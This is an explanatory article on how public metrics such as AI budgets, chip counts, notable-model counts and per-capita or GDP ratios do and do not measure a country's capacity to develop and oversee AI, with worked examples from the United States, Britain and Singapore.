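# What public metrics reveal about a country's capacity to develop and oversee AI

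## Two national capacities and the numbers used to stand for them

National AI indicators are published numbers that people use to compare countries' standing in artificial intelligence. Familiar examples are government AI budgets, specialised chip counts, researcher numbers, total private investment and international rankings. Ministries quote them in strategy papers, newspapers turn them into league tables, and forecasters treat them as evidence about what a country will do next. Each indicator stands for something that nobody can measure directly, usually either a country's capacity to develop advanced AI or the state's capacity to oversee its developers. People often read one headline figure as evidence of both capacities.

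Britain and China illustrate the difference between developing AI and overseeing it. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, probably the best-known state body for testing advanced models. Yet Britain produced one "notable" model in 2025 and China produced 35, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI lists as historically or technically significant. Its *Data on AI Models* lists a model if it advanced the state of the art, is heavily cited, has more than a million monthly users, is historically important, or cost more than a million dollars to develop. That count puts Britain level with Canada, France and Singapore, whereas a ranking of government testing bodies would very likely put it near the top.

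### What it takes to build AI

Development capacity means a country's ability to train, improve and run advanced AI models. The demands vary enormously with the task.

Training a frontier model, one at or near the best general capability available at the time, takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training one takes 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs. The finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few GPUs.

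Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training a base model. A team takes another developer's model, often one whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are free to download, and trains it further on its own language, case law or medical records. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Adaptation is also common. Epoch AI records an existing base model for 709 of the 3,731 models in its database. A country that is good at adapting models can have a busy AI industry and still be unable to make the next base model if foreign developers stop releasing theirs.

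Using AI widely is another separate achievement. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of national power lean too heavily on who produces new advances. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) calls the neglected quality "diffusion capacity", a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations. The United States leads in frontier models and infrastructure, but Microsoft ranked it 24th for AI use in the second half of 2025, with 28.3% of working-age people using it. Stanford HAI gives 61% for Singapore and 64% for the United Arab Emirates. All of these figures are estimates based on Microsoft's own telemetry, which the company adjusts for device market share, internet access and population, according to *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Errors in those adjustments could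 move a country several places but probably would not close a gap of thirty points.

Wide use therefore falls outside development capacity, even if it brings developers customers and revenue.

### Oversight as a chain

Oversight capacity is a state's ability to see what AI developers are doing, test their models, judge what the results mean, compel changes and respond to harm. These steps build on one another. Suppose a company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in banking software. Officials first have to learn that the model exists and roughly what it can do. To test it, they need skilled people, computers and access to the model. A minister or regulator then has to judge whether the results are bad enough to hold up the release. The law has to let that person order a delay or a repair, with penalties strong enough to make the company comply. If the model is released anyway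 and someone uses it to rob a bank, the state has to learn of the theft, contain the damage and fix whatever allowed it.

How closely a state needs to monitor AI development depends on what it wants to do. Barnett argues that a government that wants to slow, steer or halt AI development must be able to monitor training within its borders, and that largely the same tools serve all three aims. A government content to rely on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety practices, needs much less monitoring but gets less assurance.

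Oversight depends on every link in this chain, so being able to see, test, decide and respond does not make up for being unable to compel. Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but creates no fines for private firms, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that regulators may instead have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

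The links also seem to develop unevenly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on evidence up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds had what the report calls relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, and a similar share had them for spotting signs of risk. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and safety auditing, about a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controls on deployment. The report, written by a group based largely at Beijing institutions, relies on public information and warns against reading the results as a ranking. Public information is good evidence that an arrangement exists but much weaker evidence that it works. A secretive state could also score low because it publishes little, even if its arrangements are strong.

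### From inputs to outcomes

Most arguments about indicators are about which stage of a process they measure. A country starts with inputs such as money, chips and people. It uses them in some activity, the activity yields outputs that outsiders can count, and the outputs have effects in the world. The common indicators correspond to these stages as follows.

| Stage | Development capacity | Oversight capacity |
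|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Government AI budgets, private investment, chips, data centres, researchers | Budget and technical staff of the testing body, legal powers |
| Activity | Training runs, measured by the compute they use | Model tests, inspections, requests for information |
| Outputs | Models, papers, patents | Test reports, orders to developers, incident records |
| Outcomes | Use of AI across the economy, gains in productivity | Releases changed or delayed, faults repaired, harm avoided |

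Compute here means the processing power used to train and run models. Where a metric belongs in the table can depend on the question. For example, a research paper is an output of a university and an input to the company that builds on it. A composite index combines many indicators into a single score by rescaling, weighting and adding them. It draws on several rows, so it has no single place in the table.

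Data tend to be plentiful at the top of the path and scarce lower down, and each step down brings in other influences. Tran calls the gap between possessing resources and using them the "conversion problem". Excellent research may never reach the firms or public services that were supposed to benefit, and a locally hosted model may still depend on foreign chips and updates. Activity is hard to observe because much of the data is missing. Epoch AI has a training-compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as parameter counts and training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. For the last step, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field lacks models with validated parameters linking technical capability to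 changes in society. Even a model's coding ability is an unreliable guide to programmers' productivity.

An accurate measure of an input, such as spending, doesn't establish what outcome it will produce. Outcomes can also be a misleading measure of capacity, because a year without a serious AI accident may owe more to luck than to any regulator.

### Stocks, flows, levels and shares

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount over a period. The United States still has the largest stock of AI researchers and developers of any country, according to Stanford HAI, while the flow of them into the country has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the latest year alone. A writer can therefore use accurate data to describe either American dominance or decline, depending on whether they quote the stock or the flow.

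Comparisons can mislead when they mix periods. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) compares about $20.4 billion of American public AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 alone. Dividing the public figure by twelve gives an average of $1.7 billion a year, which changes the ratio of private to public money from 14 to 1 to about 168 to 1. The second ratio is probably too high, since a twelve-year average hides any growth in the later years. Britain's count of one notable model likewise covers a single year. Epoch AI also keeps a running total, from 2020 onwards, of models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which gives Britain 42 and the European Union 45. The longer period explains part of the difference between Britain's two counts, and the different entry rule explains the rest.

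A country's AI computing capacity can rise while its share of the world total falls. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips of equal performance, and finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country that doubled its capacity in a year of such growth would end with about 61% (2 ÷ 3.3) of the world share it began with. A higher percentage of a population can also represent fewer people, since 28.3% of working-age Americans is many more people than 61% of working-age Singaporeans.

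### Validity, reliability and lag

Validity is how well an indicator tracks what it is said to stand for. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) builds a national index from trade in goods that AI depends on, and finds that the raw index correlates almost perfectly with a count of the goods categories in which a country specialises. Exports can also include re-exported goods and imported parts, and many of the listed goods have uses outside AI. A country that assembled servers from foreign components could therefore score well on the index without training a model. For these reasons, the paper does not treat the index as a validated measure of national AI capability.

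A metric can also lack validity because a higher number might mean either better or worse. Stanford HAI counts 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Either more harm or better record-keeping could produce that rise. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which compares countries using a public incident database, treats the entries as a measure of how visible failures are to the public, not how common they are. If incident counts are read as a measure of harm, a country whose press reports failures closely can look more dangerous than one where failures go unrecorded.

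Reliability, a separate matter, is whether a second measurement of the same thing would give the same answer. An earlier version of the chapter on models, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026 and credited the United States with 50 notable models for 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. The current version uses a copy from 22 April and gives 59, 35 and 8. Both copies date from after the end of 2025, but Epoch AI continually adds new and historic models to its list, and ten weeks of additions raised South Korea's total by 60%. The order of the three countries stayed the same, so the ranking was more reliable than the counts here.

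Time lag is the delay between the date a figure refers to and the date someone uses it. It matters more when the thing being measured changes quickly. A year's lag would hardly matter for a population figure, but if computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a year-old figure covers only about 30% of what now exists (1 ÷ 3.3).

### Rank correlation

Analysts often check whether two indicators agree by comparing how each ranks the same countries. Rank correlation measures that agreement from -1 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, -1 means exactly reversed rankings, and values near 0 mean little relation. The following example uses five invented countries.

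| Country | Rank by chips | Rank by models | Rank by government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between each country's two ranks, squares it, adds up the squares and puts the sum into this formula, where *n* is the number of countries:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

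With five countries, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. The chip and model rankings differ only in that A and B swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Between the chip and tester rankings, the differences are 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1, so their squares add up to 22 and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. In this invented example, chip counts are a good guide to which countries build models but not to which ones test them.

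Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between countries. The result is the same whether country A has twice as many chips as country B or two hundred times as many. Small groups can also produce high correlations by chance. Five countries can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those orders have a correlation of 0.9 or higher with any fixed order, so a random order has about a 4% chance of reaching that level. Two indicators can also agree closely because both reflect something else, such as the size of the economy.

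### What a forecaster needs

A minister may want an indicator that shows whether a promise has been kept, or one that helps win money from the treasury. A journalist may want a single comparison that readers can grasp quickly. A forecaster needs a number that helps predict whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, which is a narrower requirement and often harder to meet.

A usable question about a metric has to name the source, the version and the counting rule in advance. For example, if someone had asked in late 2025 whether the AI Index would credit the United States with more than 55 notable models for that year, the answer would have been no on the February version and yes on the April version.

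An indicator that rises only after a country has released a frontier model may describe development capacity well but not help predict it. A forecaster needs figures that were available before the event, and a record of what followed when earlier figures were high or low. That record must concern the event being forecast. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* reports an association between its index and the later make-up of exports, but states that this does not validate the index as a predictor of growth in capability generally. Even if a chip count helps forecast whether a South Korean company will release a frontier model by the end of 2027, it may not help forecast whether the South Korean government will have compelled a developer to change one by then.

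## How government AI spending is counted

Comparisons of countries' AI efforts often start with government funding, because ministers announce it and parliaments vote on it in public. But "AI budget" can refer to very different sums, depending on the stage at which the money is counted and on what counts as AI.

### From announcement to payment

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the international rulebook for research statistics, the *Frascati Manual 2015*. It divides the budget process into seven stages: early forecasts, ministries' requests, the proposal that goes to parliament, the first vote, the final vote after any changes during the year, obligations (money the government has legally bound itself to pay) and expenditures. The first four stages show only what the government intends to spend.

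Many of the largest figures in circulation come from announcements and contract ceilings, which are not in that list. An announcement can come before any vote and cover many years. A ceiling is the most a buyer may spend under a contract. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, published AI figures mix actual spending with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans.

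A later government can also cancel spending that an earlier one announced. In August 2024, Britain's Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion for technology projects that its predecessor had promised a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Of this, £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for computing power through a programme called the AI Research Resource. A comparison based on 2023 announcements would still include the full £1.3 billion.

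A Pentagon agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how one sum moves through the later stages. The agreement, for prototype AI systems, is an "other transaction agreement", a flexible alternative to an ordinary contract. The Defense Department announced it in June 2025 with a value of $200 million, as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The later figures come from HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a data company's copy of the federal procurement record, last modified on 31 March 2026.

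| Stage | What the public record shows | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 2025 | Stated value of the agreement | $200,000,000 |
| Appropriation | Money comes from fiscal 2025 defence research and development funds | No separate figure |
| Obligation at signing | Money legally committed on the day | $1,999,998 |
| Ceiling, March 2026 | Most that the agreement could pay out | $1,999,999 |
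| Obligation, March 2026 | Total committed after nine months | About $2.0 million |
| Payment | Nothing | Unknown |

The procurement record shows that the government committed $2 million of the $200 million Pentagon AI award at signing. By March 2026, it had extended the agreement by a year and raised its ceiling by one dollar. The other $198 million may depend on agreements that nobody has signed, or it may be recorded under another number. Breaking Defense contrasted the award with other large Pentagon technology contracts, whose announced values often cover many years and guarantee only a small part of the money, but the record suggests the award may be similar. An analyst adding up American AI spending could count it as $200 million, $2 million or, if only confirmed payments count, zero.

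Federal AI contracting as a whole has the same gap. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) updates two earlier reports on contracts whose descriptions mention "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The latest batch of contracts covers September 2023 to March 2026. The last column is our calculation from the paper's totals.

| Report | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
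|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Some of the widening gap between obligations and potential value may reflect how new the contracts are, since agencies place orders under a contract over several years. The growth rate also depends on which measure is used. Between the last two reports, obligations rose about elevenfold and potential value about twentyfold.

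The choice of stage also changes each agency's apparent share of spending. Denford and colleagues count potential value as spending and give the Defense Department 98.9% of the federal total. Stanford HAI, which counts US obligations, gives the department 74% of the $0.81 billion in contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024. The department supplied only 2.2% of the $5.05 billion in grants, so its share of the combined total works out at about 12%.

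### Why official research statistics have no line for AI

Governments have long published figures on research spending in general that follow common definitions. For gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), the firms, universities and institutes that carry out research report what they spent in-house and who paid for it, and statisticians add up the answers. The government-financed part of the total accurately records the public money spent on research inside the country. However, the figures take a long time to publish, and a laboratory may not know which policy aim its grant was meant to serve.

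Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) measure R&D funding from the funder's side. Statisticians identify the budget items that may support R&D and estimate how much of each item does. These figures come out sooner than surveys of the organizations that perform the R&D, and they show the purpose of the money. They won't match the government-financed part of gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), partly because budgets can pay for research abroad and partly because payments to contractors include a profit that surveys of performers should leave out.

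Two countries' GBARD figures may refer to different stages of the budget. The OECD suggests using the amounts that parliament votes but leaves the choice to each country. Some report authorisations, others obligations and others outlays. The OECD keeps a separate database documenting how national methods differ.

Neither statistic has a separate category for AI. GBARD sorts research into 14 objectives, such as energy, health and defence, according to its main purpose. In the manual's example, a defence ministry's funding for fuel cells to power remote military sites counts as defence, even though the engineering concerns energy. By the same rule, a machine-learning system that reads X-rays belongs under health and a battlefield system under defence, while a professor's research on learning algorithms, if paid for from a university's general funding, goes under "general advancement of knowledge".

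Analysts therefore have to estimate the AI share. One approach is to multiply total research spending by AI's share of patents and publications, as *Measuring AI investment* does. Another is to search project descriptions for AI terms, as Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) did in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, using 13 funding databases from eight OECD countries and the European Union. The total they found rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2021). This method misses AI research that universities pay for out of general funds, because that money doesn't come with project descriptions.

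### Double counting, tax relief, secrecy and prices

It is easy to count the same money twice when adding up budgets. If a ministry gives a research agency $10 million and the agency passes $8 million on to universities, adding up what each body received gives $18 million, although the government spent only $10 million. Outside income can also inflate a total. In an example from an OECD manual, a government institute has a budget of 10 million, but 3 million comes from clients who pay for research, so only 7 million should count. The manual also describes a bias between countries, because figures from a government that searches inside each budget item may be hard to compare with figures from one that reads only the top lines.

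Tax relief, by contrast, can lead GBARD to understate government support. Many governments let companies pay less tax if they do research, but the manual recommends leaving all such relief out of GBARD because budgets record it inconsistently. A country that replaced its AI research grants with an equally generous tax credit would therefore appear to have stopped funding that research. The manual also excludes equity investments because the government receives an asset in return. Stanford HAI describes MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment firm, as aiming to manage $100 billion. Its purchases of company shares would add nothing to a GBARD figure, however much they helped the country's AI industry.

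Defence secrecy probably distorts counts of individual projects more than national research totals. A government can publish one figure for defence research without describing the projects, but a keyword search cannot find "AI" in an unpublished description. In the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, the Defense Department accounts for 75% of American AI contract spending in 2023, while defence makes up 0.84% of the European total. European governments may buy much less military AI, but they can also keep sensitive contracts out of public tender notices, and the published data cannot separate the two explanations. Classified American contracts are missing as well, so the true American figure is higher by an unknown amount.

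Differences in price levels also make government AI spending hard to compare across countries. Statisticians often convert currencies at purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that make a common basket of goods cost the same everywhere. Suppose £1 million is worth $1.25 million at the market rate and $1.45 million at the parity rate. The higher figure suits a grant that mostly pays local salaries, but it overstates how many AI chips the grant could buy, because chips sell at roughly world prices. Choosing the right conversion therefore requires knowing how much of the money goes to hardware and how much to salaries, which a single national figure does not show.

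### Searching contracts for AI

Stanford HAI counts government AI spending from records of individual contracts and grants rather than from national budgets. Its researchers built a dictionary of AI terms, based partly on the vocabulary of Yamashita and colleagues. Software translates European notices into English and searches every record for those terms. Language models then estimate how likely each match is to concern an AI topic. People review matches that score below 20% and all high-value contracts, and the rest go into the total without review.

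Coverage depends on where the records come from. For European Union countries, the index uses a database where governments must publish tenders above certain values, and only some countries add smaller ones. For Britain, it adds several national databases, including Scottish and Welsh ones but not Northern Ireland's. Britain's total may therefore include small contracts that Germany's omits. American records are also incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office found that 49 agencies had not reported to the main public spending database, which left out more than $5 billion of spending of all kinds in fiscal 2022.

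The 2025 edition warned that comparing countries with these data was "premature", mainly because it counted grants only for the United States. Grants are the larger channel there, at about $4.5 billion in 2023, compared with $830 million in contracts. Three pages later, the same chapter ranked governments by AI contract spending per person. The United States came first, with $1.58 million per 100,000 people for 2013–23, compared with $0.84 million in Britain.

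### A revision that reversed the order

The 2026 edition presents American and European results separately and no longer ranks them together by spending per person. Its charts still give the totals needed to calculate those figures, showing cumulative contract spending up to 2023 of about $3.22 billion in the United States and $1.14 billion in Britain. The final column below divides those totals by the populations that the 2025 figures imply, about 331 million and 68 million.

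| Contracts, 2013–23 | 2025 edition, total | 2025 edition, per 100,000 people | 2026 edition, total | 2026 edition, per 100,000 people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $5,233 million | $1.58 million | $3,220 million | $0.97 million |
| United Kingdom | $568 million | $0.84 million | $1,140 million | $1.68 million |

According to the 2025 edition, the United States spent 1.9 times as much per person as Britain over eleven years, but according to the new figures for the same period, Britain spent 1.7 times as much as the United States.

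Stanford HAI attributes the fall in the American total to a change in how multi-year awards are counted. The old method counted all obligations over an award's life if the award mentioned AI at any point, which overstated AI spending once agencies began adding AI work to older projects. If an agency signed a $10 million imaging contract in 2016 and added $1 million of machine learning in 2022, the old method would count $11 million, most of it from before the project involved AI. The new method counts only obligations from the first AI mention onwards, $1 million in this example, and ignores cancellations of earlier commitments recorded in the first year after that mention. The American contract total fell by 38%, and the grant total for the same years fell by 45%, from $19.7 billion to $10.8 billion.

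The new method seems a clear improvement for the American figure, but it doesn't explain the reversal. The drop in that figure alone would have left the United States ahead, $0.97 million to $0.84 million. Britain moved ahead because its total also doubled, and the methods appendix doesn't explain why.

Most of the British increase seems to come from a single year. Britain's cumulative total rises by about $0.60 billion in 2021, more than the 2025 edition reported for all eleven years, but by only $0.08 billion in 2022. If spending had risen as little in 2021 as in 2022, Britain's total would have been about $0.92 million per 100,000 people, slightly behind the United States. A few very large awards probably explain the 2021 jump. Over 2013–24 the average British AI contract was worth about $2.2 million ($1.59 billion ÷ 738 contracts), while the median was below $0.5 million.

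The British and American series also differ most in what they count when awards are large. The American series records obligations, while the British one records awarded amounts, which Stanford HAI notes are typically the ceilings for long-term arrangements. Under a framework agreement, a public body sets terms and a maximum budget for later purchases. If it buys very little, the full maximum can still remain in the data. An award like OpenAI's, with a $200 million maximum, would add about $2 million to the American series, while a British framework with the same maximum could add the full $200 million, equal to 13% of the total recorded for Britain from 2013 to 2024.

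The United States would lead again if less than about 58% of Britain's awarded money became obligations ($0.97 million ÷ $1.68 million). No published figure gives the British share. In the three batches of American contracts from Denford and colleagues, the shares were 74%, 15% and 8%. American contracts are an imperfect guide to British ones, but on this evidence either country could be ahead.

Adding grants and other transaction agreements raises the US total for 2013–23 to $14.59 billion, or about $4.4 million per 100,000 people, which is 2.6 times the British contract figure. That comparison is unfair to Britain because the index leaves out AI grants from British research councils. It has no systematic data on European grants.

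The treatment of prices may have changed too. The 2025 edition states that all amounts were adjusted for purchasing power, but the 2026 appendix no longer includes that sentence. Removing the adjustment would probably have lowered the British total, since British prices are generally below American ones, so it is unlikely to explain the doubling.

The revision also moved Europe as a whole ahead of the United States in the value of contracts for 2023. The 2025 edition gave $831 million for American contracts and $581 million for European ones, including Britain's. The new charts imply about $640 million and $680 million, though these figures still mix obligations with ceilings.

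### What the money buys

Even with better accounting, these totals would be a poor measure of a country's capacity to develop or oversee AI, because "AI-related" covers so many kinds of purchase. Two funders with broad scientific missions, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, supplied 79% of American AI grant money in 2024. The 2025 edition's examples of AI grants include better interpretation of X-ray images of blood vessels and unmanned aircraft that monitor soil. It also reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has invested in robotic prostheses. Such projects may be excellent uses of public money, and some will train researchers who later build advanced models. But a soil-monitoring grant contributes much less directly to a frontier model than a purchase of computing power for training does, and the series counts a dollar of each equally.

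Spending on oversight is even harder to find in these figures, because they cover contracts and grants, which are payments to outsiders. They leave out government salaries, and a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute relies heavily on its own technical staff. A government could double the number of people it employs to test AI models without raising its total in this series.

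## What dividing a budget by population or GDP does

Stanford HAI's revised contract data reversed the order of Britain and the United States in spending per person. Even if both totals had been exact, dividing them by population would have added the assumption that the amount a country needs to spend, or the effect of its spending, grows in proportion to its population.

Dividing a budget by population is about right for some spending. A country with twice as many schoolchildren needs roughly twice as many teachers to show them how to use AI. But a team checking whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon has to run the same tests whether its country has 6 million people or 340 million.

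### The assumption as a formula

Suppose the money a country needs for some task depends on its population like this:

$$S = a \times P^{b}$$

Here *S* is spending, *P* is population, and *b* describes how fast the cost rises as population rises. The remaining term, *a*, is what an analyst usually wants to know: how much a government spends once the size of the country has been taken into account. Dividing both sides by population gives the per-person figure:

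$$\frac{S}{P} = a \times P^{\,b-1}$$

If *b* is exactly 1, the population term disappears and spending per person equals *a*. If *b* is below 1, small countries look more generous than large ones making the same effort, and if it is above 1, large countries look more generous. The next table shows the distortion for three countries with the same *a*, using rounded populations of 340 million for the United States, 68 million for Britain and 6 million for Singapore.

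| Value of *b* | Effect of doubling the population | British figure per person ÷ American | Singaporean figure per person ÷ American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost doubles | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Cost rises by 41% | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| 0 | Cost stays the same | 5 | 57 |

The bottom row shows a pure fixed cost. If each government hires an identical testing team for $50 million a year, the team costs about $0.15 per person in the United States, $0.74 in Britain and $8.30 in Singapore. Ranking the countries by these figures would put Singapore far ahead, although all three teams do the same work equally well.

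Most real programmes combine fixed and variable costs. A hypothetical programme that needs $50 million for a central team plus $2 per resident for training and support would cost $62 million in Singapore and $730 million in the United States, or $10.33 and $2.15 per person. Doubling the population would raise Singapore's bill by 19% and America's by 93%, so *b* is low for small countries and close to 1 for large ones. No single exponent is right for every country, so the formula works best over a limited range of sizes. The value of *b* hardly matters between countries of similar size, such as Britain and France, because spending per person and total spending rank them in the same order.

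Dividing by gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) has the same problem as dividing by population. The ratio compares countries fairly only if the spending they need grows in proportion to national income. Salaries tend to be higher in richer countries, but the number of people a testing team needs doesn't depend on the size of the economy.

### Britain's institute and Singapore's

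Britain's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. The usual figure for Singapore's AI Safety Institute is S$10 million. Both can be converted to US dollars using exchange rates from 2026 news reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* equates £120 million with US$161 million, and The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* equates S$1 billion with US$779 million.

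| Calculated from published figures | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | S$10 million |
| In US dollars | $88.6 million | $7.8 million |
| Population | 68 million | 6 million |
| Per person | $1.30 | $1.30 |

The two governments appear to spend the same amount per person, yet the British budget is about eleven times as large.

The Singapore figure also needs care, because it is an average for a larger organisation. The institute sits inside the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which runs on a S$50 million government grant that began in October 2022. *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* gives the period of funding as "over the next five years", an average of S$10 million a year. But the grant also pays for research on privacy technology, a place for businesses to test data sharing, and the training of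 100 researchers. The government named the centre as its AI safety institute only in 2024, when the grant was well under way, according to *About Trust Technologies*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes the amount remaining as unknown.

If a quarter of the centre's money went to AI safety, Singapore would be spending about $0.32 per person, and Britain's budget would be 45 times Singapore's. But the grant could also understate Singapore's spending. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page describes its testing work as a partnership with the regulator, whose staff costs the grant probably doesn't cover.

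Britain's figure is also changing. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for its institute. The Hürriyet report gives no period for the spending, but if it were spread over three years, the yearly budget would rise to £106 million.

A testing body's total budget determines what it can do. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. In late 2024, most of the established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, and yearly budgets were around $10 million, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. On that evidence, $1.30 per person pays for a large laboratory in Britain but at most a small team in Singapore.

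The CSIS figures are also the best available evidence that testing has a large fixed cost, though the evidence is weak. Governments with very different populations settled on budgets and teams of similar size, as would happen if *b* were low. But most of the institutes were only months old, and some governments may have copied one another's starting budgets.

One country's spending can also raise another's capacity. Britain's institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and Singapore has released a toolkit called Moonshot. CSIS expects cooperation to bring economies of scale because institutes can avoid repeating one another's research. A small country that uses a larger one's tools may therefore be better able to test models than its total or per-person budget suggests.

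### The claim that Singapore spends 18 times as much

A widely repeated GDP comparison comes from *Examining Singapore's AI Progress* (Goode, Kim and Deng, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report puts Singapore's government-supported AI research spending, as a share of GDP, at 18 times the American level. The Singaporean figure combines a S$500 million budget from 2020 with a later S$180 million, worth about $491 million in total. The American figure is federal AI research spending for 2021, which the report prints as "a little over $1.5 million".

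That "million" should be "billion". The *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, lists $1.5 billion requested for fiscal 2021, and FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies* gives the same figure for the amount enacted. The misprint doesn't affect the ratio, which is 18 only if the American figure is in billions.

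The serious problem with the 18-fold ratio is that it seems to compare several years of Singaporean money with one year of American money. Singapore's first round of public AI research funding, more than S$500 million, ran from 2019 to 2023, according to *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee, 2026). The table below reconstructs the ratio using 2021 GDP of about $424 billion for Singapore and $23.3 trillion for the United States.

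| Calculation | Singapore, share of GDP | United States, share of GDP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's whole sum, one American year | $491 million, 0.116% | $1.5 billion, 0.0064% | 18 |
| Singapore's sum spread over five years | $98 million, 0.023% | $1.5 billion, 0.0064% | 3.6 |
| The same, with American defence AI money added | $98 million, 0.023% | $2.25 billion, 0.0097% | 2.4 |

The 3.6 is approximate because the years covered by the extra S$180 million are unclear. The bottom row adds defence spending, which NITRD's $1.5 billion leaves out. In the same budget, the White House listed $459 million for AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and $290 million for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The centre spent some of its money on things other than research, and the comparison omits Singapore's military research, so 2.4 is probably too low. A fair ratio for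 2021 would be around 3.

*A Tale of Two Cities* (Austin, 2026), a commentary urging Australia to imitate Singapore, still uses the higher, 18-fold figure, stating it in the present tense and without its date.

Newer data give a result similar to the corrected one. Singapore has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026). That is about S$200 million, or $156 million, a year. NITRD reports $2.98 billion of American spending enacted for fiscal 2024. Singapore's GDP is roughly $550 billion and America's is roughly $29 trillion, so Singapore spends about 2.8 times as much relative to the size of its economy. But the two American totals are not fully comparable, because NITRD's 2023 report was the first to include all unclassified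 Defense Department programmes (Federal Budget IQ, 2023).

In dollars, the United States spends about 19 times as much as Singapore. This ratio is a better guide to how many research teams each government can pay for, while the smaller ratio shows that Singapore's government gives AI research a higher priority.

A large company can spend far more on AI than either government. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was on track to invest about $80 billion that fiscal year in data centres for AI. At that rate, it would spend as much as Singapore's entire five-year plan in less than four days. The two sums buy different things, since Microsoft's data centres serve paying customers around the world and Singapore's plan pays for professors, students and research centres. But a country that wants to train a frontier model has to buy or rent the same kind of hardware as Microsoft, and having a smaller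 economy doesn't lower the price. Barnett's lower estimate for a training run was 10,000 GPUs, which would cost $300 million at an assumed $30,000 each, or almost two years of spending under Singapore's plan.

### Where ratios are the right measure

None of this makes ratios useless. They answer questions about priorities and burdens that totals can't.

A $1 billion supercomputer would cost Singapore about 0.18% of a year's GDP and the United States about 0.003%. The burden on Singapore's taxpayers would be far heavier, so buying one would show real commitment from their government. That burden matters for forecasting whether a government will keep funding AI through a recession. Share of GDP is also a reasonable way to compare political effort, provided both figures cover the same number of years and the same kinds of spending.

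Dividing by population makes sense for services whose cost rises with the number of users, such as retraining workers or providing AI tutors. It makes even more sense when the numerator is also a number of people. The share of working-age people who use AI, for example, requires no assumption about how use scales with population, because the share is the quantity of interest. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore Surpasses Traditional Economic Powerhouses in AI Adoption* reports that most high-income economies had adoption rates between 25% and 45% in the second half of 2025. Singapore's rate of 61% is therefore unusually high, regardless of its small population.

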